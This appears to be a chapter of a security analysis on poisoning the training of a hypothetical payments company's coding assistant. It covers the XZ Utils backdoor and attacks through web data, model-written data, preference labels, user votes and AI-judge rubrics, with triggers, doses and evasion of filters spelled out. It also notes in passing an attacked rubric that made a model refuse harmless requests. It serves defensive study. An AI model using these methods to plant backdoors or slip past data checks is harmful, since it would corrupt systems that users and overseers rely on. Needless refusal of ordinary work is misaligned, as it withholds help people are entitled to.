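An attacker can also become one of the controllers, for instance by taking a job at the company or volunteering to maintain software that it uses. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. In their account, a controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some authority over the process. A registry administrator who wants to harm the company has control, while a stranger who publishes poisoned code and hopes that the company will collect it has only influence.

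A hostile administrator may not need a new box in the diagram, because the administrator is already in it. The administrator's goal is different, however. Thomas's causes of unsafe controller behaviour include responsibilities, or desired end states, that would lead to the unsafe action. A hostile administrator may know what the backdoored version does and promote it for that reason. Better test reports would not prevent this. Nor would a password or digital signature, because the command does come from the administrator.

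The constraint therefore has to involve someone other than the administrator. The service could require signatures from both the administrator and the evaluators before it accepts a version. However, the second signature adds little protection if each signer relies on the other to check the version.

An analyst can use the control table to identify which hazards each controller could cause alone and who would notice. One labelling contractor at the payments company can shift only some of the ratings. The registry administrator can deploy any file and also manages the version labels that might expose it, so that role needs an independent check more urgently.

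An attacker who has a role in the pipeline also gets feedback. A contractor who learns which batches the labelling manager rejected can make later batches less conspicuous.

### The xz Utils backdoor

An attacker gained this kind of role in XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression programs on which many Linux systems depend. The case shows how someone can acquire authority over a development process and what the other controllers fail to see, although it involved no machine learning. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack from 1,020 code changes, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages.

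One volunteer had maintained the project since 2009. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. In May and June 2022, newcomers to the mailing list, whom Przymus and Durieux consider puppet accounts, pressed the maintainer to take on more help. Jia Tan gained permission to change the code that year, and in December set up the project's new home on GitHub, becoming its owner. The next day Jia Tan published a release for the first time. Over the following year Jia Tan took over most of the maintenance. Much of this work was useful, and more of it was documentation and translations than program code.

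Jia Tan also gained control over feedback. New templates for reporting problems gave Jia Tan's email address in place of the original maintainer's. According to *Closing the Chain* (2025), Jia Tan became the main contact for XZ Utils at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for faults in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. Jia Tan later asked the service to switch off a feature called ifunc when testing XZ Utils. There was an innocent reason for the request, because ifunc had a compatibility problem with the service, but the backdoor would depend on ifunc.

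The malicious changes began in January 2024. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in what looked like test files, which compression projects normally keep. The instructions for building it into the program were missing from the public repository and appeared only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download. The two often differ for legitimate reasons, so a difference would not have alarmed anyone. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ Utils, but some distributions modify it so that it loads the XZ library. OpenSSH's developers therefore had no control over a component that could compromise their program. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*).

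Two unsafe control actions stand out, neither from a published analysis: Jia Tan publishes a release whose archive contains a backdoor, and a distribution's packager accepts that release. The cause of the first action was Jia Tan's goal, since the feedback and process model were accurate. The packager's process model was false because the repository showed no sign of the extra build instructions.

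The first backdoored release caused errors in Valgrind, a program that checks how other programs use memory. This warning reached Jia Tan, who could use it to improve the backdoor. Jia Tan replaced the "test files", published a second release on 9 March and presented the problem as fixed.

The attack came to light on 28 March through feedback from outside the project, after a Microsoft developer working on the PostgreSQL database investigated why remote logins were using too much processor time. The backdoor had by then reached test versions of Linux distributions, including the Fedora 40 beta, but Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

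Vetting contributors more strictly might not have stopped Jia Tan, who for nearly two and a half years was hard to distinguish from a keen volunteer. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that hindsight may bias their interpretation, and they had no access to private conversations. A constraint on the build is more promising because it does not depend on judging anyone's motives. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes how isolating the phases of a build would have kept the backdoor out of the finished library, even with the malicious files in place.

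*A Foot in the Backdoor* (Bondi, Barroso and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Google and co-written by Thomas, applies control loops to the XZ Utils attack. It illustrates the use of STAMP, STPA and CAST, a related method for investigating past losses, and aims to show advantages over traditional threat modelling. Co-authors Holthaus and Barroso work on these methods at Google, where Barroso has applied them to dozens of critical internal systems, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). The study is the closest precedent for treating a poisoned development process as a control problem. Still, explaining a known attack is easier than finding it in advance. An analyst looking at XZ Utils in 2021 would have had to single out a tired volunteer's need for help from many other weaknesses.

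Cleaning up a model would be harder. The original maintainer of XZ Utils reviewed Jia Tan's contributions and confirmed that eight were malicious. Once those were removed, the next build no longer contained the backdoor. If the payments company found eight poisoned files in its dataset, it could delete them just as easily, but the assistant's weights would not change. The company would have to retrain from weights saved before the files arrived, or find some other way to undo what the assistant had learned from them.

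## Poisoned training data

The payments company's best chance to stop poisoned data from affecting the assistant's weights is in the data team's loop, before training starts. A program fetches the public repositories the team has chosen, and filters remove duplicates, known malware and non-code files.

An outsider has no authority over this process but can contribute to most of the sources the team collects data from. Anyone can publish a repository, propose a change to someone else's project or file a bug report that later reaches the retraining logs. The developers of the model the company downloaded ran a similar loop over web pages. Outsiders can write to those too, and the company cannot see what the developers collected.

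It can be unclear who is responsible for choosing data sources. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for securing machine-learning operations, defines eight roles. The data engineer manages the data pipeline and the data scientist should know about secure data collection, but no role in the paper's table includes deciding whether to trust a source. The development team's feedback is also weak, consisting mainly of scan results and a few samples. If 250 files in a million are poisoned and the team reads 100 at random, it has about a 2.5% chance of reading at least one poisoned file.

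### Checks made too early or too late

By 2023, researchers had published hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, usually assuming that an attacker could get the data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and whoever uses the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. The picture at an address can change after the maintainers have listed it. If the domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve something else. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning. They priced the expired domains in ten popular datasets and found that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

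They also bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave six of the ten targets the wrong label the researchers had chosen. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used the attack and found none.

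The other attack concerns Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers and instead regularly publishes downloadable snapshots. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict, usually to within half an hour, when it will copy a particular one. A malicious edit made just beforehand stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edits and reversals that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block some of the attacker's accounts.

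Both attacks exploit a check that one person makes and another relies on at a different time. In the image lists, the content changes after the check. On Wikipedia, volunteers check the content only after the program has copied it.

Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, the same kind of fingerprint that the payments company's registry uses, and the most popular download tool can discard any image that does not match. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many harmless images, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

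Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that moderators would catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

Neither remedy helps if the poison is already on the page and nobody objects to it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed reader comments through the steps that turn web pages into training data. They replaced real comments on archived pages with planted questions and answers.

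| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has reader comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%, so the filters were not reacting to the poison. The filters evaluate each page as a whole and do not separate the article from readers' comments. Advertisements never reached the training text because they load only after the crawler has saved the page.

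If 0.13% of the pages an attacker posts on end up in the dataset, the attacker must post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones included. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, although some sites may have anti-bot defences that are not visible in archived pages. The estimate is also based on a single set of filters.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage mattered.

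The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

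The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. The passages without the trigger were the control, since a model broken by training would write gibberish in both cases. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

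The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data differed by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest model and the largest.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents of this length allowed by a 0.001% limit | 71 | about 1,550 |

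The last row shows what would happen if a developer limited text from unverified sources to 0.001% of the training data. The limit would protect the smallest model, because even 100 documents were too few to install the backdoor. But it would let in six times as many documents as an attacker needs to backdoor the largest model. A percentage limit admits more documents as the dataset grows, but the attacker doesn't need more.

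Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the additional clean text. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to undo the response.

They repeated the test with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining midway. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the poisoning rate, which they varied from 0.1% to 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

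Further training of Pythia on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but too few cases were tested to explain the pattern. In fine-tuning, where all the poison came at the start, enough clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. A developer could not rely on this, because an attacker's examples are more likely to be spread through the data.

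The payments company does its own fine-tuning, so those results concern it most directly. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate reduced the number from 90 to 20. Whether forty poisoned files from one new account are enough might therefore depend on the learning rate, which the training engineer chooses without knowing about the files.

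Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and a small imitation of it removed most of the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones, and that making a model write gibberish is not the same as making it steal data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned pretraining data can make a deployed agent carry out a harmful action, which is closer to the payments company's question.

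Graf and colleagues' estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low for the same backdoor. Their planted comments were far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, averaging 37.5 words, and a page of gibberish might not pass the quality filter. So 250 documents is not a safe threshold for anything. But Souly and colleagues' study gives a good reason not to rely on a percentage alone.

### Training data written by other models

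Developers also train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A hidden instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. After fine-tuning on the remaining answers, a "student" model is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

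The filter missed the trait because it checked what the lists were about, and they were not about cats. The trait affected which numbers the teacher chose. According to earlier work summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Excluding those positions from training mostly prevents the transfer. Backdoors can also pass between models this way.

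Number lists are an unreliable channel, however. The teacher and student normally have to come from the same base model. Nief and colleagues found the effect with LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

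*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust attack based on the same idea. The researchers gave a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3, a hidden instruction to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then removed answers that hinted at the target, using about 100 word patterns and a language model informed of the attack. Student models trained on the remaining answers still favoured the target, including models from other families, such as GPT-4.1.

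The attack survived all 11 defences tested on the data. In the main tests, no filter detected more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter was a model given a full description of the attack. Having another model reword every answer often weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it. The filters were not simply poor, since the same kinds of filter caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word.

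Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the data. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In most tests, the biased teacher model had written every example. Someone who slips a few files into a public repository cannot reach such a share, but a supplier who sells the payments company a complete set of model-written examples can. The company would need to limit both the number of files from an unknown source and the share that comes from any one model.

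Testing the student for the teacher's known preferences may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students also pick up similar traits, such as a liking for a related colour, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's original trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed to the student without training on the teacher's words, through the scores a judging model gave the student's answers.

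### What filters can do

Other filtering results from 2026 are mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on data that was about 2% poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poison, because the poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Anomaly detection relies on poison looking unusual, so an attacker who knows this can evade detection by making the poison look ordinary.

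*TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with captioned images by looking for patterns that a group of poisoned examples has to share to influence training. It suppressed attacks in 19 configurations without knowing how much of the data was poisoned. But it removed good examples from clean datasets, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

Many filters compare new data with a small, verified reference set. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. For one, a single bad image in 100 was enough. *SAGE* therefore does not assume a clean reference set, and uses clean examples alongside ones that people have identified as poisoned. If the payments company used a reference set, it would have to control who could add to it at least as carefully as it controlled the main dataset.

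### Unsafe control actions and constraints for the data team

The following entries apply STPA-Sec to these attacks and do not come from a published analysis. H4 is again an unapproved assistant that can change payment code, and H5 is one that the company cannot quickly withdraw.

| The data team... | Hazard | Security constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves a list of files whose contents change before training | H4 | The training job must reject any file whose hash differs from the one recorded at review | Poison that was there at review |
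| copies a repository while it contains malicious changes that its maintainers have not yet reversed | H4 | New files must wait for a fixed period, and the team must drop any that the maintainers withdraw | Changes that nobody recognises as malicious |
| approves a dataset with enough files from one attacker to install a backdoor | H4 | The team must limit the number of files from any one account | An attacker with many accounts |
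| approves examples written by a model with unapproved behaviour | H4 | The team must know which model wrote each example, and limit the share from any one model | A trait that several models have in common |
| does not withdraw a dataset after one of its sources turns out to be poisoned | H4, H5 | The company must be able to trace each file to its origin and to every model trained on it | Weights that have already learned from the file |

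Hashes are the easiest of these to enforce, because a program can compare them without judging what a file means. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security organisation, recommends them for dataset entries. They take less work for code than for images, since common version-control systems already hash every revision. The payments company would also have to protect the list of hashes, because someone who can edit both the list and the files can make them match. OWASP also advises keeping training data in separate areas that only the people who work with it can access.

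Limits on sources are harder to set. Nobody knows how many files it takes to make an assistant alter payment code, and the number would change with the learning rate. A low limit per account still makes an attack more work, though the attacker can open more accounts. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or removing the comments. The payments company could similarly accept only files that an established project has reviewed, but it would lose much useful code from small projects.

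In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks developers to document how they create and manage their data and models. With a provenance record for each file, the payments company could find everything that came from a suspicious account and identify the last weights saved before those files arrived. The record would not show what the account's owner intended. For example, a complete provenance record for XZ Utils would have correctly named Jia Tan as the publisher of both backdoored releases, but it would not have shown that Jia Tan meant harm.

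## Human labels and preference ratings as a way in

A contractor who rates the assistant's answers has the payments company's permission to influence the model, unlike a stranger who publishes poisoned code. By this stage the assistant can write working code, and the company uses the ratings to train it to prefer one solution over another. One solution might check a customer's authorisation before sending money, while the other skips the check to run faster.

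The contractors follow the labelling manager's guidelines and send back their choices. The manager also gets feedback such as agreement rates and spot checks, but can't tell from it why a contractor chose an answer. Competent programmers often disagree about code, so a dishonest choice can pass for an honest difference of opinion.

### From ratings to rewards

A rating records only that one answer beat another. Reinforcement learning needs a score for any answer the assistant might write, including ones that nobody has rated, so developers train a reward model to supply it. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

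> P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here *a* and *b* are two answers to the same prompt, *r(a)* and *r(b)* are the reward model's scores for them, and *P* is the probability that a rater prefers *a*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number *z* into a probability, so equal scores give 0.5 and a large gap in favour of *a* gives a probability close to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that its score gaps fit the ratings as well as possible.

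Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer *a* to *b*. The reward gap that fits is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. If careless labellers flip 10% of all labels at random, the share preferring *a* becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the gap falls to ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52. The reward model still ranks *a* above *b*, as it would at any rate of random flipping below a half.

An attacker can do more harm with fewer flipped ratings by concentrating them. Suppose the company collects 10,000 ratings, and honest raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. A hundred of the comparisons involve a little-used library for paying refunds, and the only contractor who claims to know it is dishonest and picks the worse answer in 90 of them. The library's name now works as a trigger. For tasks that mention it, the fitted gap is −2.20, a complete reversal. Across all 10,000 ratings, the share favouring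 the better answer falls only from 90% to 89.2%.

A manager who rejects any batch below 85% would reject the careless labellers' work, which did little harm, and accept the attacker's. An average reflects how many labels are wrong, but not that the attacker's wrong labels all concern the same library.

This arithmetic treats the refund tasks as separate from all other tasks. A real reward model also generalises from honest ratings of similar tasks, which may bring the gap closer to zero. Only experiments can show how much effect a few bad labels have in practice.

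### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the assistant

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a model obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the less harmful of two replies. In a random share of the comparisons, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels. This imitates a labeller who writes a prompt containing the trigger and then prefers the harmful reply.

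The table shows results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is how often the model scored the less harmful reply higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

An accuracy below 50% means that the reward model usually scored the more harmful reply higher. About 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to cause this, and a test on ordinary prompts would not have detected it.

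Corrupting the finished language model took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons. After one pass of reinforcement learning, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, in models of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. This is probably because the attacker loses direct influence at this stage. The language model writes its own replies and the reward model scores them, so the language model learns the backdoor only if it happens to write harmful replies to prompts with the trigger and those replies receive high scores. More poisoned prompts create more chances for this to happen. A second pass over the data, or an attack restricted to prompts about murder, reduced the requirement to 3%.

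Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for an attacker, even though they assumed that nobody checks the labels and that both training stages use the same prompts. Still, an evaluator who tests only the finished assistant could miss a corrupted reward model. If the company reused that reward model in a later, longer training run, the backdoor might reach the assistant.

### Training directly on preferences

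*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces *r(a)* with β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the model in training writes answer *a*, π₀(a) is the same probability before this training began, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

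Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoned the same Anthropic comparisons and trained three models with DPO. When they picked comparisons at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of them, much as in reinforcement learning. Poisoning the most influential 0.5% had a similar effect. They found these by training a model on the clean data and ranking the comparisons by how strongly it favoured the preferred reply, then flipped the preferences in the top-ranked ones.

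A single labeller could hardly pick out the most influential comparisons, because that takes the whole dataset and a model trained on it, and the most influential comparisons differed from model to model. Somebody who broke into a labelling supplier's storage might manage it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also shows that careful selection helps an attacker, because it finds smaller sets of flipped labels that produce the same reward model. Without a trigger, however, the attack became much harder. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for influence, had only as much effect as flipping 50% at random.

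*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models trained with DPO. One attack swapped the labels in 5% of the comparisons and added "What do you think?" to those prompts. When a prompt included the question, helpfulness dropped by 21 to 58 points on the scoring model's scale, while honesty dropped by no more than 12. Without the question, the models' behaviour usually changed by less than 2%. Larger models were not consistently safer.

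Fu and colleagues also used dates as triggers. They poisoned comparisons whose prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and left those that gave 2022 or 2023 unchanged. A Llama 3 model's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for 2024, and was 28 for 2026, a year that appeared in none of the training prompts. An attacker could use such a trigger to keep a backdoor dormant until after the model's release.

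A version of DPO designed for noisy labels barely helped, reducing the average damage from 30.0 to 28.6 points. It allows for labels that are wrong at random, like the careless labellers' flips, but the attacker's labels are wrong in a pattern. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also distinguishes attacks from ordinary noise, which it attributes to difficult tasks, scarce experts and differences between raters.

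Even under DPO, a model can learn the attacker's preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. After training, two models favoured the attacker's answer in about 99% of poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%, but they wrote such answers less reliably on new prompts. DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which it can do while rarely writing either.

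### Thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users

If the company adds a thumbs-up button to the assistant and trains on the votes, everyone who can press it becomes a labeller. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user who can't write the model's replies could still exploit this. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers based on the result, then upvotes the harmful answer whenever it comes up. In tests, models gave the harmful answer between 43% and 68% of the time, so an attacker would have many chances to upvote it.

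One of their experiments is close to the payments company's work. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that switches off certificate checks when connecting to a cryptocurrency exchange, which would let an attacker intercept the traffic. They poisoned 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks.

False facts were harder to plant. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false news item in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, not their share, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. But when the model had to answer in its own words, it mostly returned to what it had learned earlier, and even 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. Most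 of these tests used KTO, a training method that learns from single votes, and the attack was much weaker under DPO.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes, so they could not test safeguards that a commercial service may have. Votes can also mislead training when nobody is attacking. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot system, reports that users rarely voted for a clarifying question but did vote for the final answer, so models that predicted votes favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on predicted votes and used them only as one more score when ranking candidate replies. This should also limit what a dishonest voter can achieve.

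### AI judges

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers have a language model compare the answers instead. This *AI judge* follows written guidelines, called a rubric, and developers usually test it by measuring how often it agrees with people on a benchmark.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, attacked a judge by editing only its rubric. They repeatedly had another language model rewrite it, kept the versions that did at least as well on the benchmark, and selected the one that made the judge disagree most with people on a different set of comparisons. In the most successful case, on harmful replies, the judge's agreement with people rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the other set. In blind comparisons, human reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so reading a rubric carefully may not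 expose the problem.

Models trained on the resulting labels were also worse than models trained under the original rubric. A separate judge preferred their answers in only about 40% of comparisons. In one example, the edited rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, and the trained model refused harmless requests. Such refusals are a fault, but causing them falls well short of making an assistant skip authorisation checks. The attacker also needs some sample comparisons from the target set to guide the edits.

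A majority vote of three judges reduced the largest loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 percentage points, and testing on a second benchmark didn't reduce it at all. Three judges with the same rubric are less independent than three people, and three contractors with the same faulty guidelines would have a similar problem.

An attacker could also put a backdoor in the judge. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data for a judge that compares pairs raised the attack's success rate to 98.8%. The outcome depends heavily on the attacker's access. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that poisoning through web data inflated scores by 20%, while control of the judge's weights raised them from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. In one set of tests in *BadJudge*, an attack that succeeded 95% of the time also cut accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 79% to 54%, a drop that a routine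 check should catch.

### Labelling suppliers

When a company buys ratings, the supplier is another controller between the company's manager and the labellers. The supplier recruits people, assigns tasks and often reports on quality, so the manager may depend on the supplier's assessment of its own work. The supplier is paid to deliver ratings on time, which gives it little incentive to look for faults in them. A labeller who earns a fixed amount per comparison has an incentive to hurry.

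Labellers may also care how the model turns out, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that they do. It calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The manager may have trouble distinguishing a labeller who exaggerates to outweigh colleagues from one who is planting a backdoor.

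The publicly reported incidents at suppliers appear to concern data, not labels. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors to help train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a data breach in spring 2026. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers an accusation that Scale AI, another supplier, spied on AI trainers, but neither report is evidence that anyone altered a label.

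Theft and corruption call for different constraints. Encryption and tighter access rules make a dataset harder to steal, but they don't stop a labeller with legitimate access from choosing the wrong answer. Watching labellers' screens might catch somebody who shares an account, but an attacker working at a normal pace would look like any other labeller. Theft can make corruption easier, however, because a stolen copy of the guidelines and check questions would help an attacker avoid detection.

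### Constraints on the labelling manager

The following unsafe control actions do not come from a published analysis. H4 is again an unapproved assistant that can change payment code, and H5 is one that the company cannot quickly withdraw.

| The labelling manager... | Hazard | Security constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts a batch in which one labeller supplied every rating on a subject and favoured unapproved behaviour | H4 | No labeller may supply more than a set share of the ratings on any subject | An attacker with several accounts |
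| has a labeller who favours unapproved behaviour rate answers to prompts that the same labeller wrote | H4 | Different people must write the prompts and rate the answers | Two labellers who work together |
| puts a faulty rubric into use before anyone has compared the AI judge's labels with people's on the company's own tasks | H4 | The training job must reject labels made under a rubric that has not passed this comparison | Tasks missing from the comparison |
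| stops double-checking a labeller who later favours unapproved behaviour | H4 | A sample of every labeller's work must get a second rating, however long they have worked there | An attacker who flips too few labels to stand out |
| does not withdraw a labeller's earlier ratings after learning that some were false | H4, H5 | The company must be able to trace each rating to a labeller and to every model trained on it | Weights that have already learned from the ratings |

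Continuing the second ratings matters because good work during a trial period proves little, as Jia Tan's did at XZ Utils.

Managers often find careless labellers by including hidden check questions whose answers they already know. These questions are almost useless against the dishonest contractor in the refund example, who answers honestly unless the library comes up. To catch the contractor, the manager would have to include questions about that library without knowing it is the trigger.

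Overlapping raters do better if the manager looks at more than the total number of disagreements. Suppose the contractor supplies 1,000 ratings, including the 100 on the refund library, and an honest colleague repeats a random tenth of them. The colleague would disagree with another honest rater on about 18 of those 100 repeats, and with the contractor on about 24. Roughly 8% of honest raters would have at least 24 disagreements by chance, so the total is weak evidence. But sorting the disagreements by subject would make the refund ratings stand out, with about 8 disagreements in 10 repeats.

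Unusual triggers make sorting easier and may also work better. In another attack, Fu and colleagues made models mention Tesla. The trigger "SUDO" raised the rate of mentions in a Llama 3 model by 97 percentage points, but "What do you think?" raised it by only 6. An attacker may have to choose between an effective trigger and an inconspicuous one.

A limit on each rater's influence has to apply to each subject as well as to the whole dataset. A cap of 1% of all ratings would stop one person from supplying the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the final model. That person could still supply the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model, or all 100 ratings on the refund library.

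Several accounts working together can get around a cap. One response is to require agreement among raters who usually disagree. X's Community Notes does this by estimating each user's viewpoint from past ratings and favouring fact-checking notes that users with different viewpoints find helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines coordinated manipulation of this system. Accounts could build up opposing rating histories and later agree on a single note, and labellers could do the same with a single kind of task.

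Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead limit the influence of each comparison, regardless of who made it. They analyse a simplified language model in which each answer has a list of numerical features. Flipping one label changes that comparison's gradient, which determines how training updates the weights, by exactly β*v*, where *v* is the difference between the two answers' features. The size of this change is the same whichever answer the labeller chose, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, removes the *K* comparisons whose gradients would change most if their labels were flipped, where *K* is the maximum number of labels the developer thinks an attacker could have flipped.

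Trim-K also removes honest comparisons, and the resulting error can grow in proportion to the share removed. It discards the pairs whose answers differ most, which at the payments company could include the ones that teach the assistant to check authorisation. The mathematical guarantees cover only the simplified model, although Yang and colleagues ran preliminary tests on small, more realistic models.

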